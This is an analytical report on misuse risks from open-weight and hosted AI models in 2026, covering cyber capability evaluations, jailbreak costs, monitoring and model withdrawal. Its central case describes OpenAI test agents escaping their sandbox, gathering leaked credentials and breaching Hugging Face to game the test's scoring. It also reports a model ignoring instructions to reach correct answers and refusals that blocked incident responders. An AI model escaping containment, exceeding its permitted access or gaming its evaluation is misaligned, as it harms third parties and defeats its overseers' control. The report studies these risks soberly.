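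Removing the original from a website does not remove the copies on other accounts and sites. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* similarly reports that after another site deleted image models, volunteers uploaded them to Hugging Face and built a separate website that directed people to the new copies. But three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found, and one of them has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. Removing a few busy accounts might therefore reduce casual access more than removing hundreds of originals.

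### Image models and child abuse material

Evidence that offenders choose downloadable models because nobody can monitor them is clearest for images of child sexual abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that finds such images and gets them removed from the internet. According to its report *Harm without limits* (2026), its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. They identified 3,443 AI-generated videos that year, up from 13 in 2024, though AI material is still a small share of all the abuse imagery they deal with.

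The charity reports that offenders still prefer open models because they run privately and nobody moderates them. Offenders on some dark web forums advise each other against cloud-based models for fear of being identified, and some forums ban people who try to use cloud-based models. One forum that analysts examined in December 2025 offered 202 custom models, including some that imitate known victims. Each custom model is a small add-on to an existing image model, so it is easy to copy and can run offline. If it imitates a victim, people who had no part in making it can produce new images of that child.

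The charity does not say what share of the 8,029 items came from downloadable models. Its evidence about offenders' preferences comes from communities that avoid cloud services, so it may miss people who use hosted tools elsewhere. Analysts also cannot see models that people keep on their own devices or share through encrypted networks. The evidence for the motive is still unusually direct, because the offenders themselves say they avoid hosted models because of surveillance and traceability.

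Hosting a model doesn't prevent misuse if the host fails to act. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) studied Spaces, the free demonstrations on Hugging Face that let people run models in a web browser. Of the monitored requests, 73% were sexual. Most of those were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person, and some targeted minors. The figures do not show how many requests produced an image. Hugging Face can at least shut down a Space that people misuse.

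### Does open release worsen loss of control or systemic risk?

Tse and colleagues' list excludes loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control, and systemic risk, in which failures spread through an economy or society. They left these out because they believe there is no strong evidence that publishing a model's weights makes either risk worse than keeping the model proprietary, and they promise to add both if such evidence appears.

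In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. InfoQ reports that outside investigators found roughly 700 of them communicating and coordinating, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. Hosted services can also cause widespread failures if many businesses depend on one provider.

The lack of evidence about downloaded models is less reassuring, however. Investigators could study OpenAI's agents at the company, but no single organisation keeps records for everyone who runs agents on their own computer. The most capable models have also tended to be hosted, so hosted models might well produce the first serious incidents even if open release were more dangerous.

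Tse and colleagues also list parts of both risks under accidents. They warn that when many applications rely on a few base models, shared flaws can cause "correlated and cascading failures". One example they give of such a flaw is the ability to game monitoring after deployment, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also connects to loss of control.

Open release could plausibly make a loss of control more severe, even if it doesn't make one more likely, because a provider can stop running a dangerous model on its own servers, but stopping a downloaded one would take action by everyone who runs it. The effect on systemic risk is harder to predict. When operators run different versions and update at different times, they are less likely to suffer the same new fault on the same day, but a flaw in the original model can last for months.

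Z.AI publishes open weights, so it benefits from a shorter list of risks. But the omission has limited practical effect because the framework still lists loss of control among its red lines, or unacceptable outcomes. A developer that followed the framework would have to suspend the release of any model that crossed a red line.

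## What happened when highly capable models were released for download in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, two Chinese companies released open-weight models that were better at hacking than any before them. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. Government institutes, security firms and a competitor tested the models, and their results mostly agree on how capable the models are and how little their safeguards prevent. There is much less evidence about actual harm, and people draw opposite conclusions from it.

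### The releases

Z.AI launched GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter model with a permissive licence, on 13 June, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. The *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives 16 June as the date the weights were published. KrASIA reports that by late June Z.AI's shares had risen more than 2,000% since their listing in January, as GLM-5.2 drew attention for coming closer to the leading US models.

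Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, so outsiders had independent results before the weights were due.

Z.AI was more cautious with GLM-5.3, which it had specifically trained to find security flaws through practice in controlled environments. When it announced the model on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed that no Chinese developer had previously given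 safety as a public reason for delaying open weights. Concordia was not a detached observer, since it had worked with Z.AI on its risk framework.

Z.AI then published the weights, again under a permissive licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* puts the model at 320 billion parameters, less than half the size of GLM-5.2, so it was easier to run privately even though it was more capable. At one byte per parameter, the format CAISI used for GLM-5.2, the new model's weights would just fit on four data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, while GLM-5.2's would need ten. Both models would need extra memory to run.

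The two weeks gave Z.AI time to improve the model's refusals and gave its partners a head start in looking for flaws. Everyone else had little time to fix those flaws, since some operators take months to install a repair. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models most capable of exploiting flaws, and have set no date for lifting that requirement.

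### How far behind were the downloadable models?

Testers estimate how far a new open model lags behind closed ones by finding the closed model that did about as well and counting the months between their releases. The UK AI Security Institute applied this method to GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, using two kinds of test.

The first consisted of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak code. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight usually required an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months before it.

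The second test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The institute estimated that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. The institute gave this result less weight because it had only a few such networks. A model can also stall because it loses track of a long task, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

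Together, these results give a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months the institute measured for open models released between January and September 2025. The institute may have slightly underestimated the open models because it did not try to tune them for the tests. The open models were also cheaper to run. On tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6.

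CAISI used a different method and also found GLM-5.2 about four months behind in cybersecurity, level with Opus 4.6. Across all subjects, it was about six months behind, level with GPT-5.2. CAISI combines results from several benchmarks and places every model on one scale, where an advantage of *d* points multiplies the odds of solving a task:

New odds = old odds × 10^(d/400)

If a model solves a task 20% of the time, its odds of success are 1 to 4. A model 400 points higher would have odds of 10 to 4, a success rate of about 71%. CAISI can use the scale to compare models given different sets of tests, as long as the sets overlap.

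GLM-5.2 was further behind the leading models than early reports suggested. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that as an agent it rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and SecureWorld reported that it found flaws about as well as Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos. But an attacker must also turn a flaw into a working attack, and GLM-5.2 was much weaker at that. ExploitBench measures this second ability on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, scoring each model by the share of milestones it reaches on the way to taking control of the program.

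| Model | Access | ExploitBench score | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Download | 21.4% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, second result | Download | 24% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Download | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Hosted | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Hosted | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Download | 54.4% | Z.AI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Hosted, vetted partners only | 57.2% | CAISI |
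| Claude Mythos 5 | Hosted, vetted organisations only | 78.0% | Z.AI |

The two scores for GLM-5.2 show that results can shift by a few points between runs of the same benchmark. Z.AI's figures, reported by the journalists Baptista and Chen, may differ from CAISI's by more than that, because CAISI wrote its own version of the test. But such differences are too small to explain the increase from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

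Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. On ExploitBench, K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the leading models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

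The British institute based its estimate of 4 to 7 months on matches with models released up to February. It warned that open models might not repeat the larger jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 then provided evidence that they could. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in an Anthropic report, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, had a strong ability to build complete attacks without human help. If the ExploitBench scores are roughly comparable, Z.AI's model came within three points of Mythos Preview four to five months after Anthropic announced it.

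A test by the security company Irregular suggests a longer lag. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen the same progression begin in closed models with GPT-5.2, which was released eight months before GLM-5.3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models.

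Irregular also found evidence that memorization may inflate scores for finding flaws. In a separate test, its researchers planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs they examined. A model that has memorized the original program can spot a planted change by comparison, but this wouldn't help it find a mistake that was there from the start. Closed models do this too, so memorization may inflate all the models' scores without changing their ranking much.

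SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Z.AI used the model to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old. Z.AI rated 1,097 of the vulnerabilities as medium severity or worse. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. In a six-hour test of building attacks, however, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

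The lag in ability also differs from the lag in what the public can use. CAISI measured US models with their outer safeguards turned off, so ordinary customers could not get the same results. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to vetted partners, so when Z.AI published GLM-5.3, it gave everyone an ability close to one that Anthropic had been withholding from most people. Under the marginal-risk approach, the relevant baseline was Kimi K3 and whatever attackers could get from hosted models despite their safeguards. That baseline was well short of Mythos Preview used without restrictions.

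### How well did the safeguards work?

The first reports on GLM-5.2's refusals seem to conflict. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, gave the model offensive cybersecurity tasks and questions about biology that has both harmless and harmful uses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious cyber requests, even when testers disguised them with publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusals. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

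Differences in wording explain much of the conflict. CAISI's 30 requests each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. When CAISI gave the model ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without mentioning a victim, it never refused in up to 300 rounds of work. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such tasks either. This kind of refusal training stops people who state what they are doing, which an attacker does not need to do.

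Refusing all such work would protect well against attackers, but it would also hinder defenders. According to ZURB, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI, a safety organisation, could not finish its cybersecurity benchmark.

ZURB also says that SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 through an API, so the absence of refusals was not caused by someone tampering with a private copy. The API's operator could have added classifiers, and whatever safeguards were in place let all of SaferAI's tasks through. GLM-5.2's protection was weak partly because of choices about how to train and operate it, which were separate from the decision to publish the weights.

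Z.AI said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Only the refusal training comes with the downloadable weights. When Irregular's researchers used the official weights in 13 attack scenarios, the model did not refuse in any of them.

In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards, and succeeded between 64% and 100% of the time. The same methods did not work on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic chose the methods, however, and others might have worked on Claude. Anthropic also competes with Z.AI and sells access to hosted models, so it benefits if customers and governments see a Chinese downloadable model as dangerous.

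There are still good reasons to accept the general finding. Irregular's results support it, and Z.AI, whose interests are opposed to Anthropic's, also described the model as capable enough to justify a delay. Fasano and colleagues quote CAISI's assessment of 17 September, which ranked GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The exact percentages are less reliable, since they come from one company with a stake in the result and depend on which methods it tried.

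Refusal results matter less for a downloaded model than for a hosted one, because users can remove a downloaded model's refusals. CAISI tested the models only by prompting them, so it describes its refusal results as a lower bound on misuse.

Some protections are more likely to stay in place after a model is downloaded because the user wants them. CAISI tested whether attackers could hijack GLM-5.2 with instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries or documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. In a harder test with attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking for longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as US closed ones. A company that runs the model to handle its email has a strong reason to keep this protection.

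GLM-5.3's tendency to ignore instructions could cause trouble for the same law-abiding users. Irregular told it not to output code from memory, but it repeatedly did so to reach correct answers. An operator that checks only whether the work is correct would miss this kind of failure. Irregular advises organisations to test how reliably the model keeps to restrictions before giving it more access or independence.

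### What does the absence of attributed attacks show?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, argued in spring 2026 that the alarm about an open-weight version of Claude Mythos lumped together too many unknowns. In October, with GLM-5.3 available to everyone, he observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. That is a reasonable challenge to anyone who expected disaster within weeks. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had warned about such models three days after Z.AI's announcement. Warnings like his are of little use if no outcome could count as evidence against them.

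How much the absence shows depends on how likely it is that someone would notice an attack, trace it to the model and say so publicly. Suppose *N* is the number of serious attacks one would expect attackers to carry out with the model over some period, and *q* is the chance that anyone publicly links a given attack to the model by the end of it. If the attacks are independent, then:

Probability of no attributed attack = e^(−N × q)

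The table uses invented values to show how this works.

| Expected serious attacks | No attribution, if 5% of attacks are traced | No attribution, if 50% are traced |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78% | 8% |
| 20 | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.7% | Practically zero |

If investigators can trace half of all attacks to the model used, two months with no traced attacks are strong evidence against even a modest number of attacks. If they can trace only one in twenty, the same two months make 100 attacks very unlikely but are only weak evidence against five. At that lower rate, someone who initially thought 20 attacks and no attacks were equally likely would still put the chance of 20 at about 27%.

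Nobody has measured how many attacks used downloadable models, and the known count is probably too low because attacks are hard to trace to a model that someone runs privately. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* cites the best-known accounts of criminals and spies using AI agents. These accounts come from Anthropic, which could describe the attacks because the attackers were using its hosted models. No company has equivalent records for GLM-5.3. Public lists of AI-assisted attacks will therefore tend to feature hosted models, even if attackers use downloadable ones as often.

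Attribution is probably more likely for very large attacks. If someone shut down a national power grid, governments would investigate for months and might recover the attacker's tools. Lambert's observation is therefore better evidence against a catastrophe than against a rise in ordinary fraud and extortion, which would be easy to miss among existing crime.

Two months is also a short time. Criminal groups have to build a new model into their tools and test the result, and victims may not discover a break-in immediately. ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now* reports that Joshua Saxe, who led technical work on AI security at Meta, expects states to turn models such as GLM and Kimi into powerful weapons through further training. A state that did this would have strong reason to keep it secret, and the first visible attack might come long after the model's release.

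But delay cannot explain the absence of attributed attacks forever. In the same interview, Saxe points out that people have predicted a "cyber Pearl Harbor" since the early 2000s and that it has never arrived, and he argues that AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers. Those who believe GLM-5.3 is dangerous should be able to say how long a period without an attributed attack would change their minds. If two years pass without one, and investigators have learned by then to recognise the use of particular models, the absence will be much stronger evidence against that belief than it was in October.

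Saxe is also concerned that GLM-5.2 might lead to more attacks of familiar kinds, rather than a single great attack. Cybercrime involves many kinds of work, and Saxe argues that most of it isn't held up by any one task. A private agent could speed up several tasks at once. Any increase in attacks would show up, if at all, as a gradual rise in losses, with no single incident to attribute.

The evidence of benefits is also incomplete, for different reasons. *when guardrails go wrong* argues that open models make cyber defence easier, and the best-known example is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 in its own defence. Defenders who use a model successfully often want to publicise it, while attackers want to hide, so one well-known defence and no known attack is roughly what we would expect to see even if both uses were common. Defenders may also have prevented some attacks. Before GLM-5.3 existed,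 Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, and every flaw they fixed left one fewer for GLM-5.3's users to exploit. In that case, the lack of known attacks would be partly due to the months of restricted access, and would be weaker evidence of what happens when a model is released to the public without such a head start for defenders.

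Lawfare argues that trying to keep dangerous models away from bad actors is an "unwinnable battle" and that governments should put more effort into securing their systems. Better security would help whether or not attackers are already using GLM-5.3. But the argument depends on capable models becoming available to everyone anyway, and the measured lags only partly support that. They show how soon developers have matched earlier closed models, but they don't show that any particular developer had to publish the result. A delay of several months is still useful if defenders use the time to secure their systems.

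## How much risk remains when a model is only hosted?

A developer that keeps its weights private can filter requests, ban users and switch the model off. Attackers still get past these safeguards, and in July 2026 OpenAI lost control of a model it had never offered to the public. Hosting also creates risks because customers depend on one company and its rules.

### Safeguards that attackers can break

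Hosted services differ greatly in how well they resist misuse. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), researchers at FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would need to spend to break each of four hosted models. They split known jailbreaks into parts, wrote software to recombine the parts, and tried several hundred thousand prompts about weapons and cyberattacks. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

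Finding a universal jailbreak, an attack that works in every subject, cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5, and finding one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one with their software would cost more than $14,000.

These prices are only a rough guide to the risk. They depend on FAR.AI's own tools, and for some models an expert's help produced about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. On the other hand, they don't account for the chance that the provider notices thousands of failed attempts and bans the account. They also don't measure how useful the answers would be to someone planning an attack. The gap between the providers is more informative. According to FAR.AI, other developers already use defences against every weakness it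 found, so much of the residual risk of the weaker services comes from their providers' choices.

FAR.AI also argues that people whom one service refuses will try another, so everyone's safety depends heavily on the most poorly guarded capable model they can reach. Suppose a well-guarded service turns away 100 people with harmful aims, and 60 of them get what they wanted from a poorly guarded one. The first service's refusals then prevented harm in at most 40 cases. They would prevent more harm if its model were much more capable than the alternatives, because people who switched would get less help.

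### Catching misuse after it has begun

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service. According to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group that the company believes was working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group hid its purpose from the model and broke into a small number of the targets. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

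Monitoring let Anthropic respond to those break-ins, though it did not prevent them. The company investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and shared what it learned with the authorities. It then improved its detection and classifiers.

This kind of misuse continued after these repairs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes spies, criminals and lone individuals running similar automated attacks. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic says it disrupted every operation in the report, but the report could only include operations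 Anthropic had found.

Some of the attackers also used other people's accounts. One stole an organisation's API key, the code that lets a customer's software use a hosted model, and used it to carry out further attacks for about three weeks. Identity checks do little to prevent this, because the account belongs to a real customer who may have passed them.

Bans and repairs still have some value. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and used what it learned to improve its classifiers. In September 2026 it reported finding no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. This may be partly because only vetted organisations could use Mythos, and some misuse of Fable may have escaped notice. The attackers in the report used other Claude models and evidently found them good enough, so a provider that puts its best safeguards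 on its newest model may still see most misuse on its other models.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The breach of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, began with a test that OpenAI was running on two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that it had trained to be persistent and had no plans to release. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find software flaws and build working attacks on them. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it reduced their refusals and left out the classifiers that guard its public products (OpenAI, 2026).

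The agents worked in isolated environments without a direct internet connection. They could install software through an internal server that fetched the files, and they got out of the environments through this server. The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| May | During earlier research runs, left notes for each other on the server and used it to reach the internet | An internal team saw some of this activity |
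| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server | Staff traced an alert to ExploitGym but decided not to stop the run |
| 4–7 July | Used the server so heavily that it failed | OpenAI discovered the compromise, rebuilt the server and resumed testing |
| 8–10 July | Found another way onto the internet and collected leaked Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI did not detect the escape |
| 11–16 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems, with activity there ending on 13 July | Hugging Face shut them out and announced the attack on 16 July |
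| 17–21 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI investigated an alert on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public the next day |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained administrator-level access to part of its computing infrastructure, and downloaded four private code repositories. They got from a single worker to several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They also used accounts on other companies' services. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models and datasets.

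The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, because they were looking for a way to cheat on the test. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the agents' records. Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, and writes that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages during the main period and about 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so they could trick it. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed, but enough succeeded to keep the attack going.

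OpenAI was the only company with the prototype's weights, so the breach is clear evidence that keeping weights secret does not by itself contain a model. A provider's internal tests also contribute to its residual risk, even though customers never see them. The breach is much weaker evidence about public services with safeguards, because the models were running without several of the safeguards that normally apply to customers' requests.

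After the breach, OpenAI tested how much those safeguards would have helped. In preliminary experiments, giving a model the instructions and software from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, could reduce its tendency to attack systems outside the test to less than 1% of the original level. A separate model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run OpenAI examined. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI produced all of these results itself, after it knew what to look for. METR and Redwood did not assess the safeguards, because their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour.

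Because OpenAI controlled the weights, it could stop the models once it understood what had happened. It blocked the test, shut down most uses of the prototype and related models by 23 July, and ended all training and use of the prototype two days later. OpenAI could also have stopped the test on 27 June, when staff traced the first alert to it, or left it off after rebuilding the server in July, but both times it misjudged how serious the problem was.

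The investigation also shows how hard it can be to identify the model behind an attack. Hugging Face had a detailed log of what the agents did, but when it announced the breach it did not know whether they ran on a hosted model or a downloadable one. The two companies linked the breach to OpenAI's agents after OpenAI found stolen credentials in the agents' files and Hugging Face recognised them. If the agents had been running on a criminal's own hardware, Hugging Face might have had no second set of records to compare with its own. This is a reason to treat the lack of publicly attributed attacks using GLM-5.3 as weak evidence that none took place.

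### When safeguards get in the way of defenders

Hugging Face's investigators had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. They first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests because the logs contained real attack commands, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company wrote that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Forlini later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

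The team instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and did work in a few hours that would usually take days. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs within the company's systems. Hugging Face had already detected the attack, so the refusals hampered only the effort to reconstruct it.

The problem is hard to solve by adjusting a filter, because a defender studying an attack and a criminal preparing one may send almost the same text. Suppose defenders send 950 of every 1,000 requests containing attack code and attackers send the other 50. If a filter can't tell them apart and blocks 90% of each, it stops 855 requests from defenders and 45 from attackers. Blocking only 10% would let through 760 more requests from defenders and 40 more from attackers. Whether that is better depends on how much harm each request could do or prevent.

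Knowing who is asking would help more. After the breach, OpenAI added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted organisations more freedom to use its models for security work. One advantage of hosting is that a provider can loosen a safeguard for one customer without loosening it for everyone. But somebody has to arrange that exception before an emergency. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack.

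*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, as arguing that there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones perform without difficulty. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". His company depends on open models, but it was more cautious in its own disclosure, where it said that the experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

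Sacks's argument is strongest where attackers can already get equivalent help from a downloadable model. If a hosted model is better at attacking than anything people can download, removing its safeguards for everyone would give attackers capabilities they didn't have before. One incident can't show how often refusals obstruct defenders or how many attacks they prevent, but it shows that a safeguard can create risk. An estimate of residual risk should include the harm that defenders fail to prevent because a model refused to help them.

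### Tools, permissions and autonomy

The breach depended on more than the models' hacking ability. Many of the agents shared credentials for the software server, and in June they used them to gain administrator control. They had a tool that could reach outside addresses, even though their own environments could not. Some also had far more time to think than OpenAI's customers can buy. The longer the agents worked, the more likely they were to join the exchange of messages, and no model had solved 93% of the tasks discussed there.

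These hazards come from the system around a model, so they would also exist if a company ran a downloadable model in the same way. A provider can control its model without controlling the system that a customer builds on top of it. In the 2025 espionage campaign, for example, the attackers built their own system around Claude. Anthropic attributes the campaign to more capable models, agents that can carry out a chain of tasks with little supervision, and access to software tools. People can now download software that does much of the same work as the attackers' system.

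Autonomy also gives rare behaviour more chances to cause harm. If each run of an agent has the same small, independent chance *p* of leading to an attack on an outside system, then over *n* runs:

Chance of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose that *p*, the chance of an attack in a single run, is one in 10,000. Over 1,000 runs, the chance of at least one attack is about 10%, and over 100,000 runs an attack is almost certain. If safeguards cut *p* by a factor of 100, the chance over 100,000 runs falls to about 10%, but over ten million runs an attack is again almost certain. A large reduction in a model's tendency to misbehave may therefore not be enough for a service that runs agents on a huge scale.

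The agents at OpenAI shared their discoveries, which made matters worse. On 10 July one of them found 14 leaked Hugging Face credentials and posted them where the others could see them. The same agent later found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal confidential files, and within hours hundreds of agents were using it. Sharing discoveries can greatly increase the damage when an agent finds a way out, though it doesn't change the chance that some agent will find one.

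Many of the repairs OpenAI describes would work for any model. OpenAI removed the shared credentials, restricted which addresses the agents could reach, and put high-risk work inside stronger isolation. It is also building tools to stop a whole group of tests quickly. A hospital running a downloaded model could take similar precautions, and one using a hosted model would still have to decide what its agents may read, change or send. The hosted provider can also watch for suspicious behaviour, as long as it can see enough of what the agents are doing.

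### Losing access to a hosted model

A provider's power to withdraw a model is also a hazard for the people who rely on the model, because they can lose access over a dispute they have no part in. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (13 June 2026) reports that Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied.

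According to Forlini, the government acted after receiving reports of a jailbreak in Fable's cyber safeguards. Those reports are consistent with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, because an attack can work on some requests without working on three-quarters of them, and Anthropic may have fixed the flaw before FAR.AI ran its tests.

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported on 1 July that Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5 after the government relaxed the controls. An outage from 13 June to 1 July is 18 days, which would limit a service's availability for the year to about 95%. A service that promises 99.9% availability can be down for less than nine hours a year.

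The harm from such an outage depends on whether customers have a replacement ready. Someone drafting letters may be able to switch to another hosted model quickly, but a hospital would first have to test the new model on its own work. Using several providers reduces dependence on any one of them, though one government could restrict more than one. The Trump administration also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 Sol until it could show that its cyber safeguards were strong enough.

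The same episode is evidence that withdrawal works as a safeguard. A government worried about misuse had two Claude models withdrawn from all users, then allowed them back when it was satisfied. While they were unavailable, Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.2, which no government could have withdrawn in the same way.

### Stolen weights and Anthropic's pause

A hosted model stays hosted only while its weights remain secret. A thief who copied them would have the same freedom as someone who had downloaded an open-weight model. If *t* is the chance of theft over some period, then:

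Residual risk = (1 − t) × risk if the weights stay private + t × risk if someone steals them

Suppose a hosted model's risk is 1 while its weights are private and 10 after a theft. A 5% chance of theft raises the expected risk to 0.95 + 0.5 = 1.45, which is 45% more than an estimate that ignores theft. These figures are invented, and the risk after a theft would depend on the thief. A state would probably keep a stolen model to itself, so fewer people would misuse it than if its developer had published it. But defenders wouldn't have a copy to test, and they might not know about the theft.

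The July breach is also a reason to worry about theft from inside. On 19 July, agents running in OpenAI's research environment gained administrator control over some of its computing infrastructure and reached access tokens for the service that stores its secrets. OpenAI's account does not describe this as a theft of weights, but a company that plans only for human intruders could overlook a model already running inside its network. OpenAI later moved the affected models' weights into restricted storage and removed the copies that researchers had been using.

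People can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation, and many developers forbid customers to do it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that one illicit attempt involved a Fable or Mythos model. Better protection for the weights would not have prevented it, because the answers come through the service itself.

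Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay was mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted it.

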